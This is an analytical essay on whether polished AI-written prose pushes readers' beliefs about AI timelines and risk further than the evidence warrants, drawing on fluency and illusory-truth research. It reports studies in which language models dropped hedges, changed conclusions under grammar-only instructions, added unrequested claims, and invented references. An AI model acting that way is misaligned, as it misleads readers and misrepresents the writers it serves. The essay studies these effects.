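# Does fluent machine-written prose distort public reasoning about AI?

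## What would count as distortion

A large language model learns from huge amounts of text and then writes or rewrites prose on request. Such models let people produce polished writing with almost no effort, and some of that writing is about how soon very capable AI systems will arrive and how much harm they could do. People tend to treat text that reads easily as more likely to be true. Machine-written prose might therefore shift opinion about AI further than its evidence warrants.

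Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that AI will outperform human experts at most tasks by 2030, then reads a clear, well-organised article on the subject and raises that estimate to 40%. To judge whether the change was justified, we need some account of how much the reader should have changed the estimate. We can't tell from the article's polish alone, or from the fact that the estimate changed, since good articles ought to change people's views.

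### How far a reader should move

Psychologists use the term *processing fluency* for how easy information feels to take in, whatever its content. Schwarz (2018), in *Of fluency, beauty, and truth*, explains that this feeling can mislead because people are very sensitive to ease or difficulty but rather insensitive to its source. In one experiment Schwarz describes, participants expected an exercise routine to be more demanding when the instructions were in a hard-to-read font.

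Readers do have some reason to rely on ease. Familiar and coherent material is easier to process, so ease is a rough guide to both. *Cue validity* is how well such a surface feature predicts that a claim is true or a work is good. The problem arises when a cue becomes less valid but readers keep relying on it as before. *Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026) argues that this has happened with language models, because fluent text was a useful signal when it took effort to produce, and now it takes little. In the paper's test with 81 participants, readers who had no other signal rated fluent false text about as highly as true text (6.28 against 5.78 on average, a gap that chance could easily produce). A sample this small could have missed a moderate real difference.

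The *warranted shift* is the change of belief that the evidence in a text justifies for a given reader. *Distortion* is the difference between the reader's actual change of belief and the warranted shift. The warranted shift differs between readers, because someone who already knew every fact in the text has no reason to change their belief. Later events don't determine whether a reader's shift was distorted. In *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science*, Kubsch (2026) similarly considers a reader's trust uncalibrated if they accept an AI answer because it sounded confident, even if the answer turns out to be right.

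Probability theory supplies the arithmetic, and it is simplest in odds:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio of the evidence

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Suppose the article's only real news is a test result that would have a 60% chance of occurring if expert-beating AI arrives by 2030, and a 40% chance if it doesn't. The ratio is then 1.5. A belief of 20% is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. Multiplying by 1.5 gives odds of 0.375, or a probability of about 27%. The reader who ended at 40% went about 13 points too far, in effect using a ratio of 2.7.

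If the article's evidence had been much stronger, with a ratio of 6, the warranted belief would have been 60%, and the same reader at 40% would have moved 20 points too little.

Distortion can also make readers too complacent. A fluent article about how AI progress has stalled might contain weak evidence, with a ratio of 0.9, that should move a reader from 20% to about 18%. If the reader comes away at 8%, that is a distortion of ten points. Todd (2026), *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, gives some reason to take this case seriously. It scored 18 months of forecasts and concluded that nearly everyone had expected too little progress, with the general public and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting geopolitical events) underestimating it most. A missed forecast does not prove distortion, since the forecaster may have handled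 the available evidence well. But Todd's result makes it hard to assume that any text that brings people's dates forward must be misleading.

People do not follow the odds rule exactly even when no prose is involved. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) showed 500 people signals of 16 different strengths about a question with two equally likely answers, so the experimenters knew the correct new belief. Participants overreacted to signals that were right less than 64% of the time, a likelihood ratio of about 1.8, and underreacted to stronger ones. The example's ratio of 1.5 is only slightly below that threshold. If the paper's fitted curve applies to a reader who starts at 20%, that reader would end near 28% instead of 27%, so ordinary misjudgment of weak evidence would explain very little of a jump to 40%. The comparison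 is loose because the participants could work out how reliable each signal was, and the reader of an article usually can't.

The main practical difficulty is that nobody knows the likelihood ratio of a real article about AI, and experts would disagree about it. Experimenters can partly avoid this problem by writing the same claims and evidence in two versions, one plain and one polished, and giving each to a random half of the readers. The warranted shift in belief should be the same for both groups, so if they shift by different amounts, at least one group's belief is distorted. However, if polish still has some cue validity, readers of the polished version are entitled to shift a little further. The comparison also doesn't show which group is closer to the warranted shift. A clumsy text may leave its readers short of it, in which case better prose reduces distortion.

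### Four ways for machine prose to mislead

The ease of the text may make its claims feel true. In the pure case a polished version contains exactly what a clumsier version contains, and readers believe it more. Pure cases are rare outside the laboratory. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, had people in the UK write paragraphs on political questions with and without a language model. Other readers, who did not know which was which, judged the AI-assisted paragraphs clearer and their writers more confident. The AI-assisted paragraphs also moved readers' opinions by 1.41 points more on a 0–100 scale. But readers found them far more informative too, so ease of reading may not be what did the work. (Röttger and colleagues use "distortion" for a change in how a writer comes across, which is a different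 thing from a reader's belief going further than the evidence.)

Polishing a draft with a language model may change what the draft claims. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, gave models student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021. One student had concluded that "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars". A model told to correct only the grammar removed "perhaps", a *hedge* (a word that marks a claim as uncertain). It also added a condition that the student never wrote, about waiting until the country can introduce the cars efficiently enough to benefit from them. If the same thing happened to a researcher's "perhaps by 2030", a reader could respond sensibly to the published sentence and still end up more confident than the researcher was.

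Machine-written text may contain more claims, some of them false. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 UK adults discuss political issues with language models that were trying to persuade them. They measured the *persuasive effect*, the average difference in belief between people who saw the arguments and a control group, in points on a 0–100 scale. They also counted the fact-checkable claims in each conversation, its *information density*. Across the persuasion strategies tested, each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and 19% of all claims were mostly inaccurate. An invented statistic adds nothing to the warranted shift, because it is not evidence. A reader who believes it with no reason for doubt has done nothing wrong by Kubsch's standard, but their belief is still distorted.

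Finally, many texts may repeat one view. Repetition alone makes a statement seem truer, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect, and it can also make an opinion seem more popular. Schwarz describes an experiment in which participants watched a group discussion and then estimated how many people shared an opinion voiced in it. Those who heard the opinion once estimated 57%, those who heard one speaker voice it three times estimated 67%, and those who heard it from three different speakers estimated 72%.

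The odds rule shows roughly how much such double counting could distort a reader's estimate. Three articles that rest on the same test result contain only one piece of evidence, with a ratio of 1.5, and together warrant a probability of 27%. A reader who counts them as three independent pieces multiplies by 1.5 three times and arrives at 46%. This error is easier to make when text takes little effort to produce, because one person can now publish the same argument in many different wordings.

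An alternative to all four is that readers changed their views because they learned something. Hackenburg and colleagues' results fit this explanation about as well as the more worrying one, since 81% of the claims were accurate and people ought to respond to relevant facts they did not know. A reader who now expects powerful AI sooner may also have learned something. Forecasters who work on the subject full time have been moving in the same direction and giving their reasons. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) records one forecaster's central estimate for automated coding moving from late 2029 to mid 2028. Someone who read a fluent machine-written summary of that post and moved their own date a little may have made no mistake. To show distortion, a study has to rule out learning, or at least estimate how much of the change it explains.

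### Timelines, risk and missing feedback

An *AI timeline* is a person's estimate of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. People who seem to disagree by several years are sometimes talking about different levels. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses several milestones. Its "Automated Coder" arrives when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. Its "Superhuman AI Researcher" arrives when a company would prefer AI alone to the best human researchers working without AI. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this second milestone will likely come in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their biggest reason was an estimate by METR, an organisation that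 evaluates AI systems, that progress at the AI company Anthropic had roughly doubled in pace, mostly because of AI itself.

Here, *AI risk* means the chance that advanced AI causes very large harm, up to human extinction. Beliefs about timelines affect beliefs about risk. Lifland and colleagues, for example, think that companies are not on track to make a superhuman researcher safe, so they treat an early date for its arrival as a reason for an urgent pause. These beliefs bear on policy. Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a survey favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems.

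Someone who misjudges when AI will overtake human experts may not find out for years, and by then will probably have forgotten which article changed their mind. A person who puts the chance of extinction at 10% will never find out whether that was a good estimate, because survival would not prove it wrong and extinction would leave nobody to check. Questions about cause and effect are also hard to check. Alexander (2026) points out in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that prediction markets can pay out only on events people can observe, and that whether a policy made the difference is not such an event. A market therefore could not settle whether a pause in AI development had lowered the risk.

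Some feedback arrives early. Alexander notes that in the summer of 2026 top forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of open questions in mathematics, within the year. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September, though formal validation could take several years. Forecasts of test scores have been more accurate. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimate in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress ran at about 65% of the pace in their own aggressive scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* shows that the median forecast for a test of very hard mathematics problems was 40% and the best result was 40.7%, but that forecasters underestimated the result on another test, Cybench, by 20 points. These scores help a little with timelines but give almost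 no evidence about whether a 5% or a 30% chance of disaster is the better estimate.

The lack of feedback may also make readers rely more on how a text feels. In Schwarz's account, a feeling influences a judgment more when a person has less other relevant information, and most people have very little about when superhuman AI will arrive. So fluency could matter more for this subject than for the trivia and marketing claims that psychologists usually test. That is a prediction from the theory, and it could fail if people hold firm views about AI or distrust confident writing about it.

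Laboratory experiments can isolate ease of reading by holding the claims fixed. Experiments with polished or machine-written arguments are closer to real reading, but they mix the effects of form and content. Studies of changes in people's beliefs about AI test the relevant beliefs, while surveys of published writing, and the history of a widely read essay from February 2026, help establish how much of this prose people encounter. Trials of remedies can show whether a warning or a change to the text brings the shift in readers' beliefs closer to what is warranted, or just makes them believe everything less.

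## Laboratory studies of ease of reading and judged truth

Psychologists have studied how ease of reading affects judged truth since the 1970s, mostly with one-sentence trivia statements. Their experiments come close to varying only how easy a statement is to read.

### Repetition

Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977), in *Frequency and the conference of referential validity*, gave participants 60 statements about subjects such as politics, sports and the arts, and asked how certain they were that each was true or false. Participants did this three times, two weeks apart. The statements sounded plausible, but most college students would not have known whether they were true. *That's just like, your opinion, man* gives a false example: "Divorce is found only in technically advanced societies". Participants became more confident that the statements repeated in every session were true, even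 when they were false, while their ratings of the other statements did not change.

In a typical later experiment, participants first read a list of statements, often for an unrelated task such as rating how interesting each one is. They then judge the truth of statements in a second list, which mixes old statements with new ones. Researchers measure the illusory truth effect as the difference in truth ratings between the old and new statements.

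Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, combined 182 of these studies, with 31,184 participants. On average, repetition raised truth ratings by 0.37 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.44). The standard deviation measures how widely ratings spread. If ratings on a seven-point scale had a standard deviation of one point, repetition would add a little over a third of a point.

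In 2010, Dechêne and colleagues found larger effects across 51 studies. Ye and colleagues report these as 0.53 when old statements were compared with new ones, and 0.39 when ratings of the same statements were compared before and after repetition. Ye and colleagues compared only old statements with new ones, so their 0.37 is comparable to the 0.53. Part of the drop probably comes from their correction for missing results. Small studies in this field tend to report larger effects than big ones, and Henderson, Westwood and Simons (2021), in *A reproducible systematic map of research on the illusory truth effect*, found that 96% of studies reported a statistically significant result, which suggests that some unsuccessful experiments were never published. The correction is rough because the method is less accurate when results vary this much.

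The table gives some of Ye and colleagues' averages for different kinds of experiment. They did not adjust these averages for other differences between the studies.

| Kind of experiment | Effect (standard deviations) | Number of estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary statements, such as trivia | 0.41 | 309 |
| News headlines | 0.17 | 43 |
| Opinions and marketing claims | 0.47 | 12 |
| Participants only read or listened the first time | 0.47 | 73 |
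| Participants judged truth the first time | 0.10 | 78 |
| Repetition in the same words | 0.36 | 350 |
| Repetition in different words | 0.63 | 16 |
| Test more than a week later | 0.25 | 41 |
| A sign of falsehood accompanied the first reading | −0.18 | 40 |

Repetition had almost no effect on participants who had to judge a statement's truth the first time they encountered it (0.10, with a confidence interval that includes zero). Ye and colleagues cite experiments in which repetition made statements seem truer even to people who knew the relevant facts, and to people who had an incentive to be accurate. The effect was not reliable for extremely implausible statements.

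Rewording did not weaken the effect, so an argument published in many wordings could still benefit from it. But few studies have tested rewording, and the gap between 0.63 and 0.36 could easily be due to chance.

The signs of falsehood in the last row include phrases such as "it is unlikely that". Seven estimates for such phrases average −0.57, meaning that participants later rated those statements as less true than statements they had never seen. Readers can apparently remember a strong hedge, so more is lost when a model deletes one. The "perhaps" that disappeared from the student essay on self-driving cars is much milder, though, and readers may be less likely to remember it.

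### Legibility and wording

Repeating a statement makes it easier to read, but people may also remember having seen it before and reasonably count this in its favour. To separate ease from memory, Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, varied the colour of the text instead. They showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements of the form "Osorno is in Chile" on a white screen. Participants called the statements true at about the rate expected from guessing when the text was in a moderately visible colour, such as yellow or light blue, and more often when it was in a highly visible blue or red.

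In two online studies, Aktepe and Heck (*Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, 2025) found that people read high-contrast statements faster than low-contrast ones but were no more likely to think them true. After combining their data with earlier studies, they concluded that the effect of legibility on judged truth may be less robust than psychologists had thought.

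A referee points out in the published *Peer Review File* for Ye and colleagues' paper that researchers can't fairly compare colour with repetition unless they first check that both make reading feel easier by the same amount. A change of colour may make reading feel easier by less than repetition does, so the comparison doesn't show that ease matters little.

Language models mostly change wording, and the laboratory evidence on wording is thinner. *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth* (Reber and Unkelbach, 2010) describes an experiment by McGlone and Tofighbakhsh in which participants were more likely to accept aphorisms that rhymed. *Truth From Language and Truth From Fit* (Hansen and Wänke, 2010) found that people judged statements more likely to be true when the language was concrete rather than abstract. But concrete wording can also add detail,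 which may give readers a good reason to respond to it. Using rhyme or concrete language is also quite different from replacing a muddled paragraph with a clear one.

### Two explanations

Schwarz's explanation, the most common one, is that people mistake the feeling of ease that comes from repetition or clear print for a sign of truth.

The best support for this comes from experiments that change what ease of reading signals. Reber and Unkelbach describe one in which Unkelbach first showed participants statements with known answers. For one group, all the easily legible statements were false and all the hard-to-read ones were true. When this group later judged unfamiliar statements, they accepted the hard-to-read ones more often than the easy ones. Participants who had learned to distrust clear print also became less likely to accept statements they had seen before.

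Unkelbach and Rom (2017), in *A referential theory of the repetition-induced truth effect*, propose instead that people judge truth by how well the things a statement refers to fit together in memory. Someone who reads "Osorno is in Chile" recalls what they associate with Osorno and with Chile. The first reading creates a link between the two, which is already there on the second reading. The statement will probably also feel easier to read the second time, but in this theory the coherent links make it seem true.

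Changing the colour of a sentence adds no links in memory, so Reber and Schwarz's result favours the explanation by feeling. Aktepe and Heck did not find the effect, which weakens that support. Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2016), in *The differential effects of fluency due to repetition*, found that it is harder to teach people that ease means falsehood when the ease comes from repetition than when it comes from colour. Repetition may therefore have an effect that ease alone does not. Both explanations could be partly right. *Cognitive processes underlying the repetition-based truth effect* (2026) used response times to separate the stages of a decision, and found that repetition made reading quicker, biased people towards answering "true", and made evidence for that answer build up faster.

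Smooth machine-written prose could make almost any claim more believable if claims seem truer when they feel easy to read. If coherent links between ideas are what make claims seem true, then smoothness matters less than whether the parts of the story fit together, and a plainly written scenario could be as convincing as a polished one.

### When ease is good evidence

It isn't always a mistake to trust a statement because it feels easy. Reber and Unkelbach use Bayes' theorem, the same rule as the odds calculation for the 20% reader but written in probabilities, to work out when ease is a reliable guide:

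P(true | fluent) = P(fluent | true) × P(true) ÷ [P(fluent | true) × P(true) + P(fluent | false) × P(false)]

The left-hand side is the probability that a claim is true, given that it reads easily. P(fluent | true) is the share of true claims that read easily, and P(fluent | false) is the share of false claims that do. P(true) is the probability the reader would give the claim before considering how easily it reads.

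Suppose 60% of true claims and 40% of false claims read easily, and the reader starts at 50%:

0.6 × 0.5 ÷ (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.30 ÷ 0.50 = 60%

Here, ease of reading justifies a rise of ten percentage points. The likelihood ratio is 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5, the same as for the test result in the earlier example, so the same ease would justify moving from 20% to 27%.

Now suppose that most writers polish their drafts with a language model, and 98% of true claims and 97% of false claims read easily. By the formula, the probability that an easy-to-read claim is true is 0.98 ÷ (0.98 + 0.97), or 50.3%, so ease should make almost no difference to a reader's judgment. A reader who gives ease its old weight will still put the probability at 60%, nearly ten points too high. Whether polish has already lost this much value as evidence of truth in research papers is an empirical question.

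Reber and Unkelbach instead consider only statements that a person has met before, and assume that repetition makes true and false ones equally fluent. The two fluency terms then cancel, so the probability that a fluent statement is true is the share of true statements among those the person has met. If that share is 90% and people accept 60% of fluent statements, roughly the rate that Unkelbach and Stahl found in an experiment with 71 students, people will be right 58% of the time (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4), which is better than guessing. Reber and Unkelbach conclude that people are justified in using fluency to judge truth as long as most of the statements they meet are true.

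I would call this a defence of believing what one hears in an honest environment.

Fluency is a reason to rate one statement above another from the same environment only if true claims are, on the whole, easier to process than false ones. Reber and Unkelbach suggest why they might be. The Great Pyramid has one true height and many possible false ones, so people should hear the true figure more often than any particular false one. True statements should also fit together better. *The Not So Illusory Truth Effect* supports a similar view with a formal model in which believing repeated statements more makes people more accurate if their source usually tells the truth but sometimes makes errors.

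These arguments apply better to settled facts than to forecasts. Nobody yet knows when AI will overtake human experts, so if people repeat the correct date more often than the wrong ones, it can't be because they know it is correct.

*Truth feels easy* (Nahon, Teige-Mocigemba and colleagues, 2021) reports five experiments, with 712 participants, on whether true information feels easier to process. People rated true statements as easier to read than false ones, and correct calculations as easier to read and to listen to than incorrect ones. But the difference did not appear for statements whose truth they didn't know. Information felt easier when it matched what people already believed, whether or not it was true. For an open question about AI, the 60% and 40% in the example may therefore have been closer to 50% and 50% even before language models. An article may also feel easy to a reader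 mainly because they already agree with it.

### Learning to ignore ease

People can adjust how much they rely on ease of reading when judging truth if they get enough feedback. Scholl, Greifeneder and Bless (2014), in *When Fluency Signals Truth*, ran five experiments with between 43 and 88 students each. In the first, 88 students judged 56 obscure statements, some easy to read and some hard. All the statements were true, but after each answer a computer gave the students rigged feedback on whether they were right. For one group, the feedback always marked "true" as correct for easy statements and "false" as correct for hard ones. For the other group, the feedback was unrelated to legibility.

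Scholl and colleagues counted how often students answered as if easy to read meant true; chance would produce 50%. In the group for which legibility was a sign of truth, the figure rose from 52% in the first half of the experiment to 58% in the second. In the other group it went from 48% to 46%. Three further experiments added a final round without feedback, and students who had learned to treat legibility as a sign of truth continued to do so. In one of these experiments, the final round used cramped, upside-down text instead of faint colours, and the groups still differed, at 61% and 47%.

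This is limited evidence of unlearning, because the students for whom legibility was useless mostly answered near chance from the start and so had little reliance to lose. Most of the experiments therefore show people learning to use a helpful cue. Reliance on a useless cue clearly fell between the first and second rounds only in the fifth experiment. The students also got immediate feedback on whether each of dozens of answers was right, which readers of AI forecasts do not get.

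A warning would be easier to give than feedback, but the results on warnings conflict. In Ye and colleagues' data, the effect was 0.34 when experimenters said before the first reading that some statements might be false, and 0.44 when they did not, but this difference disappeared after accounting for other features of the studies. Warnings just before the final judgment made no difference either. However, the referee's report cites experiments by Jalbert and colleagues in which a warning before the first reading helped, and Nadarevic and Aßfalg (2016), in *Unveiling the truth*, reduced the effect by explaining it to participants and asking them to prevent it. Perhaps a specific warning works better than a general one, though these studies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

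Telling people that a source is unreliable has also had mixed results. Reber and Unkelbach describe an experiment by Begg and colleagues in which participants learned that all statements from a male source were true and those from a female source false, or the reverse. They later accepted the "false" statements more often than new ones, apparently because they had forgotten which source each came from. But across 16 estimates in Ye and colleagues' data, such cues reversed the effect on average (−0.73).

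### Hard text

If easy text makes people too trusting, harder text might make them think more carefully. *Progressing the Development of a Collaborative Metareasoning Framework* reviews evidence that people feel strongly that they are right when an answer comes to mind quickly, so harder text might weaken that feeling. Alter, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2007) seemed to confirm this in *Overcoming Intuition*. They gave 40 students three problems whose obvious answers are wrong, and students who read the problems in a hard-to-read font made fewer mistakes.

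The finding has not held up. *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems* (Meyer, Frederick and colleagues, 2015) combined the original experiment with 16 attempts to replicate it and found no effect on the number of correct answers. Hard-to-read fonts slowed people down slightly, but there was little sign that people reasoned any better.

Difficult writing can also impress people. Eriksson (2012), in *The nonsense math effect*, showed 200 people with postgraduate degrees the abstracts of two published papers, one of which had an added sentence containing an equation that made no sense in context. Participants tended to rate the research with the equation more highly, except for those with degrees in mathematics, science, technology or medicine. But Oppenheimer (2006), in *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity*, found that needlessly long words made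 readers think the writer less intelligent. Readers may have taken difficulty as a sign of expertise in the first study and of bad writing in the second. Language models can produce technical-looking text as easily as plain text, so a study that only compared smooth prose with clumsy prose would miss one way the models can mislead readers.

### From trivia to forecasts about AI

A forecast about AI resembles the trivia in that most readers don't know the answer. The opinions and marketing claims in Ye and colleagues' data may be the closest match, since nobody could check them either. Repetition affected them about as much as it affected trivia, but this comparison rests on only 12 estimates.

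Students in Unkelbach and Stahl's study called about 59% of repeated statements true. If they would otherwise have said "true" half the time, and if the difference reflects a change in belief, then as a rough estimate, repetition had the same effect as evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 1.4. That would raise a reader's estimate from 20% to about 26%. A reader who also took proper account of the test result in the earlier example would end at about 35% instead of the warranted 27%. This eight-point distortion would still not explain a jump to 40%. The calculation probably overstates the effect of polished prose, because repetition has stronger effects than legibility in these experiments, and because a reader with real arguments to consider may rely less on feelings.

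The effect of polish may also depend on what else people read. Reber and Unkelbach cite experiments in which ease mattered most when an easy statement followed several harder ones, although Aktepe and Heck looked for this pattern and did not find it. According to the referee's report, repetition also has more effect when people judge a mixture of repeated and new statements than when all are repeated. Ye and colleagues could not confirm this, but they had only five estimates from studies that kept repeated and new statements apart. If contrast matters, polished articles would have the greatest advantage while many others are still clumsy. They would lose much of that advantage once nearly everything is polished, even if readers never learned to discount polish.

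Clear wording can make people believe a long argument more because it feels true, because they have understood it, or both. Short statements like "Osorno is in Chile" don't raise this problem, and experiments on such trivia can't show how much each reason contributes.

Arguments about AI also tend to have several steps. Suppose a scenario needs five things to happen, each with an 80% chance if the previous ones have happened. The whole scenario has a 33% chance (0.8 to the fifth power), and every further step lowers it. But a step that fits well with the others also adds coherent links, which could make the story seem more true according to Unkelbach and Rom's theory. Experiments with single statements cannot show whether readers of long scenarios mistake this added coherence for higher probability.

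## What happens when a language model polishes an argument

*Polishing* means having a language model rewrite a person's draft to improve its expression. The rewrite can also change the content, by giving better reasons, removing doubts or reaching a different conclusion. Several experiments compare people's own writing with machine-written versions, but few measured what readers came to believe, and none kept the content exactly the same.

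### How AI-assisted writers come across

In the largest of these experiments, Röttger and colleagues collected political opinions from 1,501 people in the UK in the summer of 2025. Each person responded to three statements from a list of 100, on subjects such as immigration and climate policy. They rated their agreement with each statement from 0 to 100, listed at least two reasons as bullet points, and then wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. A version of Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT produced a second paragraph for them. The researchers randomly chose whether to give the model only the rating, only the bullet points, or the whole paragraph with an instruction to "improve" or "rewrite" it without changing its length. The writers could then edit the model's paragraph until it reflected their opinion.

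Writers edited only 23% of the machine's paragraphs, mostly in small ways, and preferred the machine's version to their own in 63% of cases. Even when the model had received only a number and had to supply every reason itself, writers edited fewer than 30% of its paragraphs.

Another 10,017 people read the paragraphs without knowing that AI had written some of them, and rated the text and its writer on 29 characteristics. The main comparison leaves out the 16% of cases in which writers clearly preferred their own version, since they would probably not have published the AI-assisted one. On scales from 0 to 100, readers found the AI-assisted paragraphs clearer (+9.5) and far more informative (+23.4). The writers seemed more confident (+7.8), more optimistic (+9.6), better educated, and more extreme in their political opinions (+4.5). The effects were about the same size for all three models.

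These averages combine two quite different uses of a model. Writing a paragraph from a bare rating adds content, while rewriting a full paragraph mostly changes how it is expressed. Averaged over the 20 characteristics that readers rated from 0 to 100, the change in readers' impressions depended on what the model had received:

| What the model received | Average change in ratings (points) |
|---|---|
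| Rating only | 10.5 |
| Bullet points | 10.2 |
| Full paragraph, "improve" | 6.0 |
| Full paragraph, "rewrite" | 4.8 |

So about half of the change remained when the model had the writer's whole text. That remaining change is the study's closest measure of polish alone, but it probably still reflects some changes in content, because a model can add or sharpen a reason without making a paragraph longer. The 23.4-point gain in informativeness is an average over all four conditions, and much of it may reflect reasons the model added.

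Greater clarity may explain some of the apparent extremity. Writers who seemed more extreme also tended to seem clearer (a correlation of 0.52) and more confident (0.60). Clear writing makes a writer's position easier to see, so writers with firm views may look more extreme. If clarity were the only cause, though, readers should have understood the writers' views better. Röttger and colleagues compared readers' impressions with what the writers had reported about themselves, such as how confident they were, and found that AI assistance made the impressions less accurate.

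This matters for forecasts, because readers will give a forecast too much weight if they think the forecaster is surer than they really are.

### Trust and persuasion

Röttger and colleagues then tested 8,798 new readers to see whether these impressions affect what readers do and believe. In the first test, 802 people played a game that economists use to measure trust. For each of four paragraphs, a reader received 20 pence and could give any part of it to the paragraph's writer. The researchers told readers that the writer would get three times that amount and could send some back. Readers gave 1.56 pence more, on average, to writers who had used AI.

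In the second test, 7,996 people rated their agreement with political statements before and after reading a paragraph about each one. The 1.41-point advantage for AI-assisted paragraphs mentioned earlier comes from this test.

Both tests used the same 800 paragraphs, in pairs of one human and one AI-assisted paragraph by the same writer on the same statement. The researchers chose the 200 pairs in which AI assistance had changed readers' ratings most in the main study and the 200 in which it had changed them least. In the pairs with the smallest changes, AI assistance increased trust in writers by only 0.58 pence and had no detectable effect on persuasion. In those with the largest changes, it increased trust by 2.49 pence and moved readers' opinions by an extra 2.87 points.

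Röttger and colleagues take this to suggest that the effects come from AI changing how readers perceive the writer, not from AI assistance as such. They have good evidence that assistance alone does not produce the effects, since AI-assisted paragraphs that gave readers much the same impression as the originals were no more persuasive. It is harder to establish that the change in perception produces them, because the researchers sorted existing paragraphs into groups with large and small changes instead of assigning the changes at random. AI changed the ratings of weak paragraphs most, so the group with large changes probably contains many pairs in which the human paragraph was poor and easy to beat.

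The AI-assisted paragraphs in the group with large changes may have persuaded people because they gave more reasons. In all 400 pairs, the model had only bullet points to work from, and the researchers sorted the pairs partly by ratings of informativeness. The 1.41-point average also combines two unusual groups, so it may not hold for a typical paragraph.

Even the larger figure is modest. If 2.87 more points of agreement meant 2.87 more points of probability, a reader who would end at 20% after the human paragraph would end at about 23% after the AI-assisted one. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.2 would justify the same difference. This is only a rough guide, because agreeing with a policy is different from expecting an event, and a long article might have a larger effect than a paragraph.

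### Edits that change the claim

Polishing could have a larger effect if it changes what the text claims. Abdulhai and colleagues examined this with the 86 student essays on self-driving cars. Each student had revised a first draft after an expert commented on it, so the researchers could compare the students' revisions with revisions by GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku.

To measure changes of meaning, the researchers used software that turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The students' revisions moved their essays a short distance, in many different directions. The models moved the essays further, mostly in the same direction, and replaced more of the vocabulary. When asked for a general revision, the models added emotional language, with 37–54% more positive words and 24–38% more negative ones. Comparing the lists shows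 that something has changed but not what, so the examples are more informative.

In the essay that lost its "perhaps", the model made a worse error: it reversed the student's reason but kept the conclusion, so the argument no longer made sense. The student had doubted that America was ready because "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". In the edited version, "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", yet America is still not ready.

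Another student gave arguments for and against self-driving cars and concluded in favour of the cars. The opponents' points included the difficulty of learning to use the technology, lost profits in other industries and situations in which a car cannot make a decision. GPT-5 mini reduced these points to a remark that the technology is imperfect and needs development and regulation. It then called continued investment and deployment "the responsible course", which the student had not said. The new version makes a stronger recommendation and gives readers fewer reasons to doubt it.

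Abdulhai and colleagues picked these examples to illustrate the problem, so we can't tell from them how often a model changes a conclusion. The instructions also affect how much a model changes. In the main tests, the models received the draft along with the expert's comments on its evidence, reasoning and wording, so even a model told to correct only grammar had suggestions for changing the content. Without the comments, grammar edits by Gemini and GPT-5 mini changed the meaning only about a third as much. The instruction that the researchers labelled "minimal" told the model to rewrite the essay at a similar length, which is more than a minimal edit. A writer who asks only for grammar corrections probably takes a much smaller risk than one who asks for a rewrite.

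*CLEAR* (Huber and Niklaus, 2025) reached a milder conclusion about some of the same essays. Huber and Niklaus had older, openly available models improve several collections of arguments, including the ones on self-driving cars, and concluded that the meaning did not change. They relied mainly on automatic measures of features such as tone and structure, and read only a sample of the texts. These measures could easily miss a deleted "perhaps" or a reversed reason, so the two papers may disagree more about what counts as a change of meaning than about what the models did.

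Huber and Niklaus also noticed that the best of their models left bad arguments in place. It neither explained nor removed one student's odd claim that a self-driving car could get confused by satellite navigation and drive down a flight of stairs. When an essay cited sources, the model sometimes invented more. Yet two people who compared originals with rewrites, without knowing which was which, preferred the rewrite 79% of the time. A weak argument in better prose, supported by an invented reference, could shift readers' views more than is warranted, though this comparison measured only which text people preferred, not whether they believed it.

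Such edits could change what readers believe about AI timelines. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 30% chance that AI will outperform human experts at most tasks by 2030, and writes that this "might" happen. A model changes "might" to "is likely to", which a reader takes to mean 60%. If the reader starts at 20% and gives the researcher's opinion the same weight as their own, they will end at 40%, when the researcher's real opinion would have taken them to 25%. The changed phrase would add 15 points to the reader's estimate, while repetition would add only about six if it had the same effect as it does on trivia. None of these experiments measured how often models change a stated probability in this way.

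### Hedges and sources in a chain of rewrites

Some text goes through a model more than once. One person may use AI to write a report, another may use it to summarise the report for a newsletter, and a reader may then ask AI to summarise the newsletter. Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, tested an extreme version of this, with chains of 100 steps. At each step, Gemini 3.0 Flash received only the previous version and an instruction to pass on "the important parts" to another AI. This task is closer to repeated summarising than to polishing, so we should expect some content to be lost.

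One starting text was a 195-word news article about a plan to renovate a city's libraries, in which the researchers had marked 26 details. Across 100 runs, an average of about nine details remained at the end, when the text was down to around 50 words. The name of the city always remained. Quotations lasted only a few steps, and hedges such as "likely to increase" typically had a half-life of one step. Even a single summary of a cautious forecast may therefore lose the caution.

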